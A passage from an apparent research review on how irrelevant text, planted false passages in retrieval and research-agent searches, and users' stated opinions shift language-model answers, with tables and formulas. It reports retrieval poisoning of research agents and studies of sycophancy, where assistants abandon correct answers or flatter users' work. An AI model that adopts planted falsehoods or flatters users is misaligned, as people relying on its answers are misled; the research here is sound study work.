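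The two most striking figures in the table are less typical. Gemini's instability of 13.6% is the highest in the study, but the invented words also raised its average accuracy by 8.5 points, so the effect is visible in the average. Mistral's worst-tail degradation of 53.2% is an average over only 19 questions. A different correction, which uses half of the answers to pick the worst questions and the other half to measure the drop, gives 61.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 40.0% to 74.8%, so the drop is real but its size is uncertain.

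The subtraction can also remove too much. True instability can't be smaller than the change in average accuracy, yet gpt-oss-120b has an instability of 1.2% even though its average accuracy fell by 2.1 points. Zhang and colleagues say their correction is not an unbiased estimate. A low instability score may also just reflect low initial accuracy. GPT-4.1 had an instability of only 1.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, but it answered only 3.8% of questions correctly to begin with, so few correct answers could become wrong.

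### Which answers change

Adding irrelevant text hardly changed the results on most questions. On MMLU-Pro, the 10% of questions where results improved most and the 10% where they worsened most accounted for 88% of the total change.

On one question, GPT-5.4 had to compute 22 / 2 + 9. Without added text, it opened with the wrong option, 19, then worked out in its explanation that the sum was 20 and corrected itself. With invented words in front of the question, it opened with 19 again and also wrote in its explanation that 11 + 9 = 19. On another question, it had to choose which of several vowels lacks a vertical axis of symmetry, from options that included some consonants. It chose Z without added text and E, the correct answer, with added text.

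Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 classify the errors behind GPT-5.4's largest changes. On MMLU-Pro, 62% of the errors that appeared with the added text were calculation errors. Of the errors that disappeared, 37% were calculation errors and 21% were misreadings of the problem. Nearly all the changes on SimpleQA were false facts appearing or disappearing. The percentages are rough because a model did the classifying, but the added text doesn't seem to introduce one particular kind of mistake.

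The affected questions differ from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation of Δᵢ between models was 0.00, whereas it would be positive if some questions were easily affected regardless of the model. Sampling noise can't explain this result, because each model's changes were fairly reproducible when the researchers split its answers in half. They calculate that a true correlation of 0.30 between two models would still have measured at least 0.22. Any two models shared about 8 of their 50 worst-affected questions, compared with about 5 expected by chance. The small excess may come from hard questions that leave several models unsure.

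This makes the failures difficult to predict. A developer can't compile a list of fragile questions with one model and use it to protect another. Three models also judged whether each question was ambiguous or left out necessary information, but their judgments were unrelated to both the size and the direction of GPT-5.4's changes.

### Why copying does not explain the flips

Contextual entrainment, which favours words that have appeared in the context, can't be the whole explanation here. "Grfogdm" is not a plausible answer to any question, so raising its logit doesn't change the relative odds of the real options, and the added text has to change those odds to change the answer. Entrainment also doesn't explain why nonsense corrects as many answers as it spoils.

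Irrelevant text may change answers by directly lowering the correct answer's logit. Niu and colleagues found that irrelevant statements and random words did this slightly in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, but not in the post-trained version. A uniform drop would mostly turn right answers into wrong ones, but Zhang and colleagues found that similar numbers of answers changed in each direction. They did not look inside the models for a mechanism. Added words take some attention weight from the question and change its position in the context. Either effect could disturb the calculation without favouring right or wrong answers.

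The model's uncertainty partly predicts how much irrelevant text will change its answer, but not in which direction. The correlation between uncertainty and the size of the change is a modest 0.21. This probably understates the link, because measurement noise would have limited even a perfect relationship to about 0.43, but uncertainty still leaves a lot unexplained.

Some irrelevant text shifts answers in a consistent direction. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) gave models yes-or-no questions about images, along with text unrelated to the image. In most settings the models said "yes" less often, and accuracy generally fell. The shift was usually larger when the prompt presented the same text as possibly related to the image. When the context is confusing, models may fall back on a default answer to a two-option question, but the options in a science exam have no such default.

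### Longer text and longer reasoning

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on MMLU-Pro with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tokens of invented words. Just 10 tokens made both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 measurably unstable. More text generally increased the instability, but the worst-tail degradation stopped growing after 100 tokens for GPT-5.5, while it kept rising up to 10,000 for GPT-5.4.

The length of the filler also influenced which questions it affected. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens had a correlation of 0.59 with those caused by 100 tokens, but only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000. Long filler therefore does not simply amplify the effects of short filler, and a test at one length is a poor guide to the effects at another.

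GPT-5.4 was unstable not only after invented words but also after random real tokens, random web pages, and a conversation in which it had already answered 20 other questions from the same benchmark. The earlier questions caused the most instability, perhaps because they most resemble the new question. On MMLU-Pro, the changes caused by different kinds of text had an average correlation of 0.37, so the changes fell partly on the same questions.

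Reasoning before the answer helped a good deal. GPT-4.1 has no reasoning mode, but Zhang and colleagues could ask it to think step by step, which is known as chain-of-thought prompting:

| Benchmark | Instability, brief answer | Instability, step by step | Worst tail, brief answer | Worst tail, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 4.3% | 1.3% | 19.7% | 6.4% |
| GPQA | 5.6% | 2.3% | 22.7% | 3.7% |
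| Humanity's Last Exam | 1.0% | 0.8% | 5.4% | 4.8% |
| SimpleQA | 3.1% | 1.7% | 11.8% | 7.6% |

The arithmetic example suggests one reason. If a model states its answer first, it has to choose while the options may be nearly tied, and its explanation must then either support or contradict that choice. Working through the steps first usually leaves one option clearly ahead. SimpleQA may have benefited less than the two multiple-choice tests because recalling a fact involves fewer steps.

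Even low reasoning effort removed most of GPT-5.4's instability and brought it close to GPT-5.5. Raising the effort from medium to high did not further reduce either model's worst-tail degradation. At high effort, GPT-5.4 made almost no calculation errors, but it still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

Other experiments found less benefit from reasoning. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added a red herring, a passage irrelevant to the task, to 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam and tested 38 models. Models that reason by default lost as much accuracy as those with no reasoning mode, although the margins of error leave room for a modest difference. This compares different models, whereas Zhang and colleagues compared the same model with and without reasoning. A red herring also looks like part of the problem, so a model that reasons may reason about it, but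 it is unlikely to use a nonsense string such as "grfogdm" in a calculation.

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, generated five answers to each question and sorted them by length. When the context contained misleading text on the same topic, the longer answers were less accurate on every benchmark they analysed. Longer reasoning therefore didn't solve the problem, but this doesn't prove that it made the answers worse, because a model that is already confused may write more.

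### Training can make answers less stable

To see where instability comes from, Zhang and colleagues tested copies of OLMo-3 7B that its developers had published from many points in its training. They used 1,000 tokens of added text and a simpler multiple-choice test, and read the probability of the right option directly from the model, so they didn't need to sample answers repeatedly.

Instability appeared gradually during pretraining, as the model got better at the test. It rose sharply at the start of the next stage, which uses more selective data, then settled at a lower level while accuracy kept improving. Supervised fine-tuning, the post-training stage that uses example answers, changed accuracy only a little but raised instability substantially. Direct preference optimization raised both accuracy and instability.

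Two other model families show the same difference between base and post-trained versions. After post-training, instability rose from 3.7% to 6.3% in Qwen3.5 9B and from 6.7% to 8.4% in Gemma 4 12B. Gemma's worst-tail degradation rose from 24.5% to 40.7%, although its accuracy without added text improved by 20 points.

Post-training might do this by making models more confident. If the added text reverses a narrow preference, a less confident model might lower the probability it gives the right option from 55% to 45%, and a more confident one from 90% to 10%. Both are reversals, but the second counts eight times as much towards instability. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also gave post-trained models the chat format they were trained on but gave base models a generic one, which weakens the comparison.

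Training data may also matter. An early copy of OLMo-3 had an instability of 6.5% after further training on a mixture of question-answering and general text, and 5.2% after training on mathematics and code instead. The two mixtures raised accuracy by nearly the same amount. The developers' final mixture gave the best accuracy and also the highest instability, 6.9%.

### Larger models and irrelevant text

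None of this isolates the effect of size. The studies that do so disagree about its direction:

| What the researchers changed or added | Models | Effect of greater size |
|---|---|---|
| Letter case and separators | Several open families, up to 72B | Sensitivity falls |
| Wording of the prompt | Llama 2 chat, 7B to 70B | Spread in accuracy rises slightly |
| Format of questions about images | Qwen2.5-VL, 7B to 32B | Deviation in accuracy falls from 7.1 to 2.6 points |
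| Format of questions about images | Gemma 3, a smaller version to 27B | Deviation in accuracy rises from 3.9 to 5.9 points |
| Long distracting documents and chats | Qwen3, 0.6B to 32B | Robustness rises, then levels off |
| A short irrelevant start to the model's reasoning | R1-Distill, 7B to 70B | Accuracy falls |

The broadest evidence that size helps comes from Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, who tested 50 open models. They measured what happens inside the calculation of an answer. In "He is a green hand", the last two words together mean "beginner", which neither means alone. To measure such an interaction, the researchers mask words and record v, the log odds of the right answer:

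I = v(green, hand) − v(green) − v(hand) + v(neither)

Here v(green) is the value with "hand" masked, and so on. They then change a detail of the prompt, such as "Answers" to "ANSWERS", and measure the same interaction again as I′. The sensitivity of that interaction is

|I − I′| / [(|I| + |I′|) / 2]

The measure is 0 if an interaction doesn't change and 2 if it reverses sign. A model's score is the average over its important interactions, many questions and several pairs of prompts. Scores ranged from 1.27, for the post-trained Qwen2.5 72B, to 1.75, for the base version of Mistral 7B. Even the lowest score is equivalent to one version of an interaction being about four and a half times as strong as the other. Most of the important interactions were unstable even when the model's answer stayed the same.

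Within each series, larger models had lower scores. The improvement was mainly in interactions among a few words, while interactions among many words were about as unstable as in smaller models. Qin and colleagues found the same trends when they paraphrased prompts for open-ended tasks.

Lee and colleagues tested irrelevant text more directly by adding random documents, random chat histories or misleading text on the same topic to tasks that included reasoning, search and tool use. Larger Qwen3 models lost less accuracy, with the clearest improvement between 4 and 8 billion parameters, but the 14- and 32-billion versions were almost identical. Most of the added texts were over 12,000 tokens long, so the result concerns small amounts of relevant information in a long context, not short additions. *Promptception* (2025) found a similar plateau when it varied the prompts of models that read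 images. A version with 1 billion parameters was very sensitive to the changes, while versions with 8 and 38 billion were less sensitive and about equal to each other.

The clearest result in the other direction comes from *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave reasoning models tasks in mathematics, science and programming, but began each model's written thinking with the first 10% of some reasoning about an unrelated question. For example, a model asked to solve a polynomial might have its thinking begin with text about photosynthesis. The model could then continue however it liked.

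The larger R1-Distill models were normally more accurate, but when the researchers inserted a short part of some irrelevant reasoning, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. In two other families, s1.1 and EXAONE Deep, accuracy also stayed flat or fell as model size increased. The larger models' disadvantage shrank when the researchers inserted a longer part of the reasoning, and accuracy was roughly flat across sizes when they inserted all of it.

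When asked whether a passage of irrelevant reasoning addressed the question, the larger models were right nearly every time. But in 28 of the 30 failures that the researchers read, the 70-billion-parameter model had continued with the irrelevant topic. In 29 of the 30, it had stopped at least once to check its work, but only for mistakes within that topic. Instructing the models to look for and correct errors made almost no difference. Adding "But wait, let me think again" to the end of the inserted text helped somewhat, but the larger models still did worse than the smaller ones.

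### What explains the disagreement

Irrelevant text lowers some models' accuracy more than others', partly because they start at different levels. *DAGGER* (2026) added distracting details to mathematics problems in Bangla. Llama 3 8B lost only 3.2 points on one test, which the paper attributes to its low starting accuracy of 26.4%. Qwen 2.5 3B fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on another test.

Even two models with similar starting points can swap places when the measure changes. Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, embedded the passage needed for each question in up to 2,048 tokens of text, most of it irrelevant. On questions that require several facts, the results were:

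| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with 256 tokens | 57.5% | 50.5% |
| Accuracy with 2,048 tokens | 30.5% | 26.0% |
| Points lost | 27.0 | 24.5 |
| Share of starting accuracy lost | 47% | 49% |
| Fall in log odds | 1.13 | 1.07 |

The larger model is slightly less robust when the drop is measured in points or log odds, and slightly more robust when it is measured as a share. With only 200 questions, these differences don't mean much, and the irrelevant text probably lowered both models' performance about equally.

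Starting accuracy can't explain the results with inserted thoughts, though, because the larger models started with higher accuracy than the smaller ones but ended below them.

Part of the conflict also comes from the choice of measure. Qin and colleagues, whose study included the Llama 2 chat models, found that larger models within a series were less sensitive. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Cao and colleagues on the same chat models, in which the standard deviation of performance across prompts rose from 0.133 at 7 billion parameters to 0.156 at 70 billion. Both findings can be true, because a larger model might process a reworded question more consistently but still vary more in its score if it does very well with a suitable prompt. The 70-billion-parameter model scored only 9.4% with its worst prompt and 45 points higher with its best.

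The choice of average can also mislead. Lee and colleagues combine their 11 tests with a harmonic mean, which gives great weight to the lowest score. Adding random documents cut an 8-billion-parameter R1-Distill model's harmonic mean by 64%, but its ordinary average by about 25%. Much of the difference comes from a single test of tool use, where the model's score fell from 10.2% to 1.7%.

The task also matters, even within one family of models. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) put irrelevant numbers into the worked examples given to Llama 2 models. On complex problems, only the 7-billion-parameter model clearly got worse. On simple problems, the effect showed no steady trend with size, possibly because following the answer format mattered as much as the arithmetic.

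The biggest difference is probably where the irrelevant text appears. Invented words and random documents come before the question, and a model can treat them as text written by someone else. An inserted thought appears in the model's own reasoning, where almost everything in training was a real attempt to answer the question. On the Bayesian account, the inserted thought is therefore strong evidence about what comes next, and larger models, which are better at continuing a line of thought, will continue this one too. The weaker trend for longer insertions fits this explanation less well, though it may only mean that longer passages also divert small models.

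Post-training seems to help in one study and hurt in another, which may be because the studies changed prompts in different ways. Qin and colleagues found that almost all post-trained models were less sensitive to formatting than their base versions, while Zhang and colleagues found post-trained models less stable after irrelevant text. Post-training uses many prompts with instructions and answer options, so it can teach a model that the difference between "Answers" and "ANSWERS" is unimportant, but it may include few prompts that begin with a page of irrelevant text.

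Nobody has yet run the pseudo-word test on one family of models at several sizes. The nearest evidence is Zhang and colleagues' comparison of three OpenAI models without reasoning, which differ in much more than size. On MMLU-Pro, worst-tail degradation was 19.7% for GPT-4.1, 26.2% for GPT-5.4 and 10.0% for GPT-5.5. On SimpleQA, the figures were 11.8%, 7.4% and 11.0%, respectively. GPT-5.5 is the steadiest of the three on most of the benchmarks, but degradation did not consistently fall from one model to the next.

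## One bad passage among many good ones

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search for documents before answering a question and put the passages they find into the model's context. If nineteen passages are accurate and one is false, the false one can do a surprising amount of damage. *Context Engineering for Trustworthiness* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this happens because models give disproportionate influence to whichever kind of material is rarer in a mixed context. *Pavlov's Dog and Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a position paper that shares several authors with the first, calls this associative amplification and treats it as a general property of language models. The damage does occur, but there is only weak evidence that rarity causes it.

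### Twenty passages, one of them false

Wang and colleagues built a test set of about 7,600 questions. Each comes with accurate passages and one kind of bad passage: fake news, false facts, hate speech or private data. One question is about the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux. The accurate passages describe her as a French actress and singer born in Bordeaux. The bad passage gives her mother tongue as English.

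The main experiment used contexts of 20 passages of standard length. The researchers raised the number of bad passages from 0 to 19 and rotated the passages through all positions, so that order would not affect the averages. GPT-4o graded each answer on its agreement with a reference answer and on its freedom from bad material. "Response quality" is the average of the two grades. A single fake-news item among twenty accurate passages lowered the quality of GPT-4o's own answers by 23%. Three small models showed a similar early drop:

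| Bad passages out of 20 | Qwen2 1.5B | Phi-2 | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.1 | 72.1 | 74.0 |
| 1 | 61.9 | 66.0 | 67.0 |
| 2 | 59.2 | 64.0 | 68.0 |
| 3 | 54.6 | 65.2 | 69.0 |
| 10 | 55.2 | 64.2 | 66.0 |
| 15 | 54.3 | 63.3 | 68.0 |
| 19 | 47.8 | 52.5 | 66.0 |

The first bad passage lowered Qwen2's score by 12.2 points, and the next 18 together lowered it by another 14.1. The grading may exaggerate this pattern, because an answer that repeats one falsehood may score about as badly as an answer that repeats several.

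The pattern was less regular in a test where models had to write a function using code blocks, some of them faulty. GPT-3.5's success rate fell from 100% to 90% when 5% of the blocks were faulty, and to 83% when 10% were. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B's rate fell less at the first step, from 97% to 95%, than at the second, when it fell to 85%. With only 100 test cases, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

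The position paper adds that harmful text can distort answers even when it makes up less than 3% of the context, and that excerpts of non-standard Swahili helped a model understand Kenyan users despite making up less than 5% of the context. It doesn't report the effect of different amounts, so it can't show whether the first few passages matter more than later ones.

### The rule from animal learning

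Both papers explain the effect with a rule that the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner developed in the 1970s. When a dog repeatedly hears a bell before it gets food, it comes to associate the two. Each pairing changes the strength V of that association by

ΔV = αβ(λ − total strength of all cues present)

Here α is how noticeable the cue is, β is the speed of learning and λ is the greatest total strength the food can support. With αβ = 0.3, λ = 1 and no other cue, the bell's strength rises from 0 to 0.30, 0.51 and 0.66 over three pairings, because each pairing closes 30% of the remaining gap. If a light already predicts the food perfectly, the total strength is already 1, so a bell added to the light gains no strength.

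Wang and colleagues let Vᵢ stand for the probability that a model bases its output on passages of type i. They also multiply the strength of the other types by a coefficient γ:

ΔVᵢ = αᵢβ(λ − Vᵢ − γ × sum of the other strengths)

They then set λ to 1 and assume that all the strengths add up to 1. The other strengths must therefore add up to 1 − Vᵢ, which gives

ΔVᵢ = αᵢβ[(1 − Vᵢ) − γ(1 − Vᵢ)] = αᵢβ(1 − γ)(1 − Vᵢ)

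The paper instead prints αᵢβ(1 − Vᵢ)/(1 − γ), dividing by 1 − γ where it should multiply. The error hardly affects the fitted curves, because the researchers combine everything that multiplies (1 − Vᵢ) into a single number, k, and estimate it from each model's behaviour.

Wang and colleagues note that γ is normally 1. At that value, the corrected rule predicts no change, and the printed rule divides by zero. The position paper uses the standard rule, which also predicts no change if the strengths add up to 1 and λ is 1. The original rule therefore does not predict that a rare passage gains influence over a model in this setting. Wang and colleagues get that prediction by letting γ differ from 1. The position paper gets it mainly by assuming that rare cues have a high α, but that assumption would explain almost any result unless someone measures α separately.

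### A rival explanation

Applying the fitted rule n times, starting from zero, gives

V = 1 − (1 − k)ⁿ

Now suppose that a model has no preference for rare material, and that each bad passage independently has a probability p of spoiling the answer. The probability that at least one of n passages does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The two formulas are identical. With p = 0.3, one bad passage spoils 30% of answers, two spoil 51% and three spoil 66%. Each additional passage adds less harm because it can't spoil an answer that another has already spoiled. A close fit between the Rescorla–Wagner curve and a model's behaviour is therefore not evidence of a preference for novelty.

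The same reasoning could explain why some curves fall again when nearly all the passages are faulty, which the simple rule doesn't predict. If each accurate passage has some chance of supplying the right answer, losing one of the last two matters much more than losing one of twenty. GPT-3.5's success rate in the code test fell by 10 points when the share of faulty blocks rose from 90% to 95%, as much as at the first step.

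Two other features of the test set could make the first bad passage the most harmful. The template for fake news specifies two rewordings of the same falsehood, and the researchers could extend the set with further rewordings or different source labels, so a second passage may add little new information. The false passage may also be more relevant than the accurate ones. In the Darrieux example, only the false passage names her mother tongue, and the model has to infer it from the accurate ones.

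To separate rarity from these other causes, an experiment would have to change how unusual a bad passage is without changing anything else. For example, a prompt could contain nine accurate encyclopedia passages, one advertisement with a false answer and ten irrelevant passages. In one version the irrelevant passages are also advertisements, and in the other they come from the encyclopedia. Both versions have the same number of true and false answers, the same length and the same passage positions. If models give more weight to rare material, the false advertisement should cause more wrong answers when it is the only advertisement. If the advertisement has a fixed chance of causing a wrong answer, the two versions should produce about the same number of wrong answers. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) uses a related design, splitting or merging records while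 keeping their content fixed.

The experiment should also measure how harmful each passage is on its own, because p varies a lot. In *MisleadQA* (2026), a false passage alone led models to a wrong answer on 75% of questions they could otherwise answer, and a true passage that did not apply to the question did so on 29%.

### Adding more bad documents

Evidence from newer systems confirms that one document can do most of the damage. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested research agents, which plan searches, read what they find and write a long report. For each of 100 tasks, the researchers created documents that all supported the same false conclusion and slipped between zero and five of them into the search results. They counted a report only if it endorsed the conclusion as its own. The table gives the average for two open-source agents, each run with three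 models, next to what independent chances would predict:

| Misleading documents | Reports adopting the false conclusion | Prediction from independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 54.7% | (54.7%) |
| 2 | 59.5% | 79.5% |
| 3 | 61.0% | 90.7% |
| 5 | 58.3% | 98.1% |

The harm levels off much sooner than it would if each document had an independent chance of misleading the agent, probably because tasks differ in how vulnerable they are. If a false conclusion convinced an agent every time on 60% of tasks and never on the rest, documents after the first would do no further harm. This explanation also doesn't require the agent to favor rare passages. Google's Gemini Deep Research came closer to independence, adopting the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three, where independence predicts 61%.

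*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026), which used only three passages per question, found that the first bad passage does not always do the most harm. Of the 74 questions GPT-4o had answered correctly without any passages, it got 28 wrong when given three Wikipedia passages, 31 when one passage was bad, 34 when two were, and 42 when all three were. The third bad passage added the most errors, perhaps because it replaced the last accurate one, though the differences are only a few questions.

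### Repetition can beat rarity

Repeating a claim can make models more likely to prefer it, which is evidence against the idea that they generally favour rare material. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters on conflicting tables about invented people, places and products, so the models could not rely on stored knowledge. Most of them preferred a table from a government source to one from a social media user. When the social media table appeared twice, all 13 preferred its claim, even though both copies named the same user. The repetition moved the preference by an average of 30 points. Naming two users above a single copy moved it by only 6, so the repeated text mattered far more than the number of sources.

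Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, found a similar result using web documents on contentious yes-or-no questions. In all four models tested, up to ten rewordings of one opposing document changed the answer more often than the same number of distinct opposing documents (69.8% versus 62.9% for Llama 3.1 70B). With only one or two documents, distinct ones worked better. Repetition had less effect when the context already contained one document on each side.

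These results don't rule out that a lone passage has more than its proportional share of influence, but less than a majority. Repeating a claim also doesn't always give it more influence. *Shortcut Before Circuit* (2026) found signs that a value loses influence when it is repeated many times within one slot of a document.

### When models miss a short passage

There is also evidence that models use short passages less well than long ones. In *Lost in the Haystack*, Bianchi, Koretsky and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on questions whose answer was in one passage, hidden among documents on similar topics that did not contain it. The short version had only what was needed to answer, while longer versions added supporting material. On biomedical questions with roughly 20,000 tokens of other documents, GPT-4o scored 77% with the short version and 98% with the long one. Gemini 2.0 Flash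 scored 48% and 73%. Both models scored at least 96% when given the short version without the other documents, so the difficulty was in finding or using it among them.

Length may not be the only cause. The researchers kept the other documents fixed, so a longer passage also made up a larger share of the context. The longer biomedical passages also repeat the name of the genetic variant in the question, which gives a model more to match.

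Position mattered much more for short passages. Gemini's accuracy fell from 94% with the short passage at the start of the context to 33% with it near the end. With the long passage, it fell only from 84% to 65%. *Lost in the Middle*, an earlier study of 2023 models by Liu, Lin and colleagues, found a U-shaped curve, with the best results when the relevant document was at either end of the context. GPT-3.5's accuracy could drop by more than 20 points when the document was in the middle, at worst to below its score with no documents. No single position is safe or dangerous for all models.

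These findings are compatible with one bad passage having a large effect. GPT-4o's 77% is low only compared with 98%. In most cases the model still based its answer on about one sentence in 20,000 tokens, so that sentence's influence was far greater than its share of the text.

A passage affects an answer only if the model finds it and then accepts it. The model finds it more easily when its wording matches the question and few other passages match equally well, since attention weight depends on match and not on length. Once the model finds the passage, it is likely to dominate if it answers the question directly and nothing else in the context does. Suppose a false sentence is as easy to find as the short biomedical passages were for Gemini, and the model accepts half of what it finds. The sentence would spoil 47% of answers from the start of the context but only about 17% from near the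 end. Wang and colleagues rotated positions, so their results average over such differences.

For research agents, when a document arrives matters more than its place in a list. Zhu and colleagues found that placing misleading documents at the top or bottom of the search results made almost no difference. But agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the documents were there from the beginning and 85.5% when they arrived just before the final write-up. When a document arrives last, the agent does no later research that could turn up contrary evidence.

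A model can also miss bad passages when its only task is to look for them. In the small study *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Pro found 18 of 30 errors planted in ten documents, and a much smaller share in a larger set of 48.

### Training models to discount bad passages

Wang and colleagues propose a remedy called RW-Steering. They fine-tune a model to label each passage as appropriate or inappropriate and then write its answer, with both parts in one training text. The two parts belong together because, in earlier attempts, models trained only to recognize bad passages often still used them. They also add training examples with at most three bad passages, in varying positions and among varying numbers of good ones.

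After this training, Qwen2's response quality stayed between 74 and 78 at every mixture from 0 to 19 bad passages. Wang and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 39.8% for their best model, but averaged over the 20 mixtures, the published scores rise by about 36% for Qwen2, 23% for Phi-2 and 11% for Llama 3.2.

Human ratings suggest a smaller benefit. People also rated a sample of answers from one model, Gemma 2 2B, in a setting with a fixed mixture of good and bad passages. Response quality rose by 18 points in GPT-4o's grades but by 8 in the human ratings. Most of the gap arose because GPT-4o rated the untrained model's answers as much less clean than people did. In that setting, simpler fine-tuning on good answers worked about as well as RW-Steering. RW-Steering also has trouble with subtle falsehoods, sometimes discards useful passages, and may need retraining for contexts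 of more than 20 passages.

All the models that received this training had fewer than 3 billion parameters, and it seems no one has since tested it on a larger one. There is little other evidence on the effect of model size. Naphade measured how far documents moved the answers of ten Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The fitted curve falls from 18 percentage points for the smallest models to 12 for the largest, but size explains only about half of the variation. Zhu and colleagues ran three models in two agents. The most capable model adopted the most false conclusions in one agent, and the least capable did in the other.

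Before the experiment, those three models had each classified every document in the final set as misleading when asked to verify it with a search tool. Telling the agents to verify evidence as they worked lowered adoption in one of the two agents from 60–76% to 37–57%, depending on the model. The models could recognize the misleading documents, but they often didn't check them while writing a report.

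## How a user's opinion, hint or wording changes the answer

A user's opinion can mislead a model as easily as a document can. Suppose a model correctly picks C when asked whether the capital of Australia is (A) Sydney, (B) Melbourne or (C) Canberra. If the user adds "I think the answer is B", the model may pick B instead. This shift towards a user's stated view, whether or not it is true, is called sycophancy. Giving some weight to the user's view is reasonable, because users are often right, but a model that knows the capital of Australia shouldn't change its answer because of a guess.

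### Early evidence on size

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues gave models questions on subjects such as politics and philosophy from imaginary users who first described themselves and their views. Larger models repeated the user's preferred answer more often, according to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). The trend held up to 52 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate highly, did not reduce the effect and sometimes increased it.

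Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, repeated the test on Google's PaLM models. Agreement with the user rose by 19.8% from the 8-billion-parameter model to the 62-billion-parameter model, and by another 10.0% from there to the 540-billion-parameter model. Instruction tuning raised it by 26.0% in the smallest model.

These questions have no correct answer, so the models had no stored fact that contradicted the user's view. Wei and colleagues also suggest that larger models may be better at working out which option matches that view, which would explain part of the trend. The trend did not appear in every model family. The blogger nostalgebraist reran one of the tests on OpenAI's base models in 2023 and found little or no sycophancy.

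A second test used 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. When the user gave no opinion, all the instruction-tuned models except the smallest rejected nearly all the sums. When the user claimed to be a professor of mathematics and agreed with the sum, models of every size tended to agree too.

### Why people's ratings reward agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found similar behaviour in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user suggested a wrong answer, even when the user added "but I'm really not sure". The assistants also praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to have written it, although authorship is no evidence of quality. When the user challenged its answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

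To look for a cause, the researchers analysed 15,000 pairs of responses from data used to train Anthropic's assistants, in which people had marked the response they preferred. GPT-4 compared the responses on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user, and the researchers used a statistical model to estimate how well each feature predicted people's preferences. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed the chance of a response being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and people also tended to prefer truthful responses.

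Assistants usually learn from a preference model, a second model trained to predict ratings of replies. Sharma and colleagues tested the one behind Claude 2 on common misconceptions, comparing its scores for replies that agreed with the user and replies that corrected them. The agreeing reply scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. That figure exaggerates the problem, because each agreeing reply was the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts and the bare corrections gave no explanation. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

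Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning against this preference model, but they were already present when it began. Using the same preference model to pick the best of up to 32 sampled responses reduced two forms. People's ratings are therefore one cause of sycophancy, but earlier stages of training must also contribute.

### How hard the user pushes and how firmly the model holds

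Since an answer flips only when the push exceeds its lead, a falling flip rate can mean that users influence the model less or that it was more certain to begin with. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured the two separately in 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. They used two-option questions that the models answered correctly without pressure, then added one of 13 kinds of text:

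| Added text | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| User believes the wrong answer, very unsure | 17% |
| User believes the wrong answer, very sure | 47% |
| Most people chose the wrong answer | 21% |
| User offers money for the wrong answer | 33% |
| A random person supports the wrong answer | 46% |
| An expert supports the wrong answer | 55% |
| User's identity, or a reward for no particular answer | under 1% |

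Telling a model that the user is a professor did almost nothing unless the text also pointed to an answer.

The effect of model size depended on post-training. Larger base models had a bigger lead for the right answer but were also slightly easier to push, and their flip rate showed no clear trend with size. In post-trained models, the lead grew nearly three times as fast with size and the push weakened, so larger models flipped less. Post-training made the model more robust in 17 of 23 matched pairs. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer.

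This seems to contradict the PaLM results, in which size and instruction tuning both increased sycophancy. The type of question probably explains part of the difference. On a factual question, a larger model's greater knowledge makes it favor the correct answer more strongly, which can offset its stronger response to the user. Knowledge doesn't have this effect on a question about political opinions. The false sums don't fit this explanation, since the PaLM models knew the answers, but the user in those prompts was also a mathematics professor. Training methods have also changed since then.

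### What a bare opinion is worth

Suppose a user picks the right option on 70% of four-option questions and spreads the wrong picks evenly, at 10% each. This user is seven times as likely to name B when B is right as when C is right, so "I think the answer is B" provides about 1.9 nats of evidence for B over C. A model whose log-odds favor C over B by 1 nat should switch to B, but it should keep C if they favor C by 4 nats. If the user guesses at random, the statement provides no evidence.

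*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared models against this kind of standard. The researchers asked 13 versions of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters the same questions with and without a sentence naming one of the answer options, and read the probabilities of the answer letters directly. They also varied who named the option and how reliable that person was.

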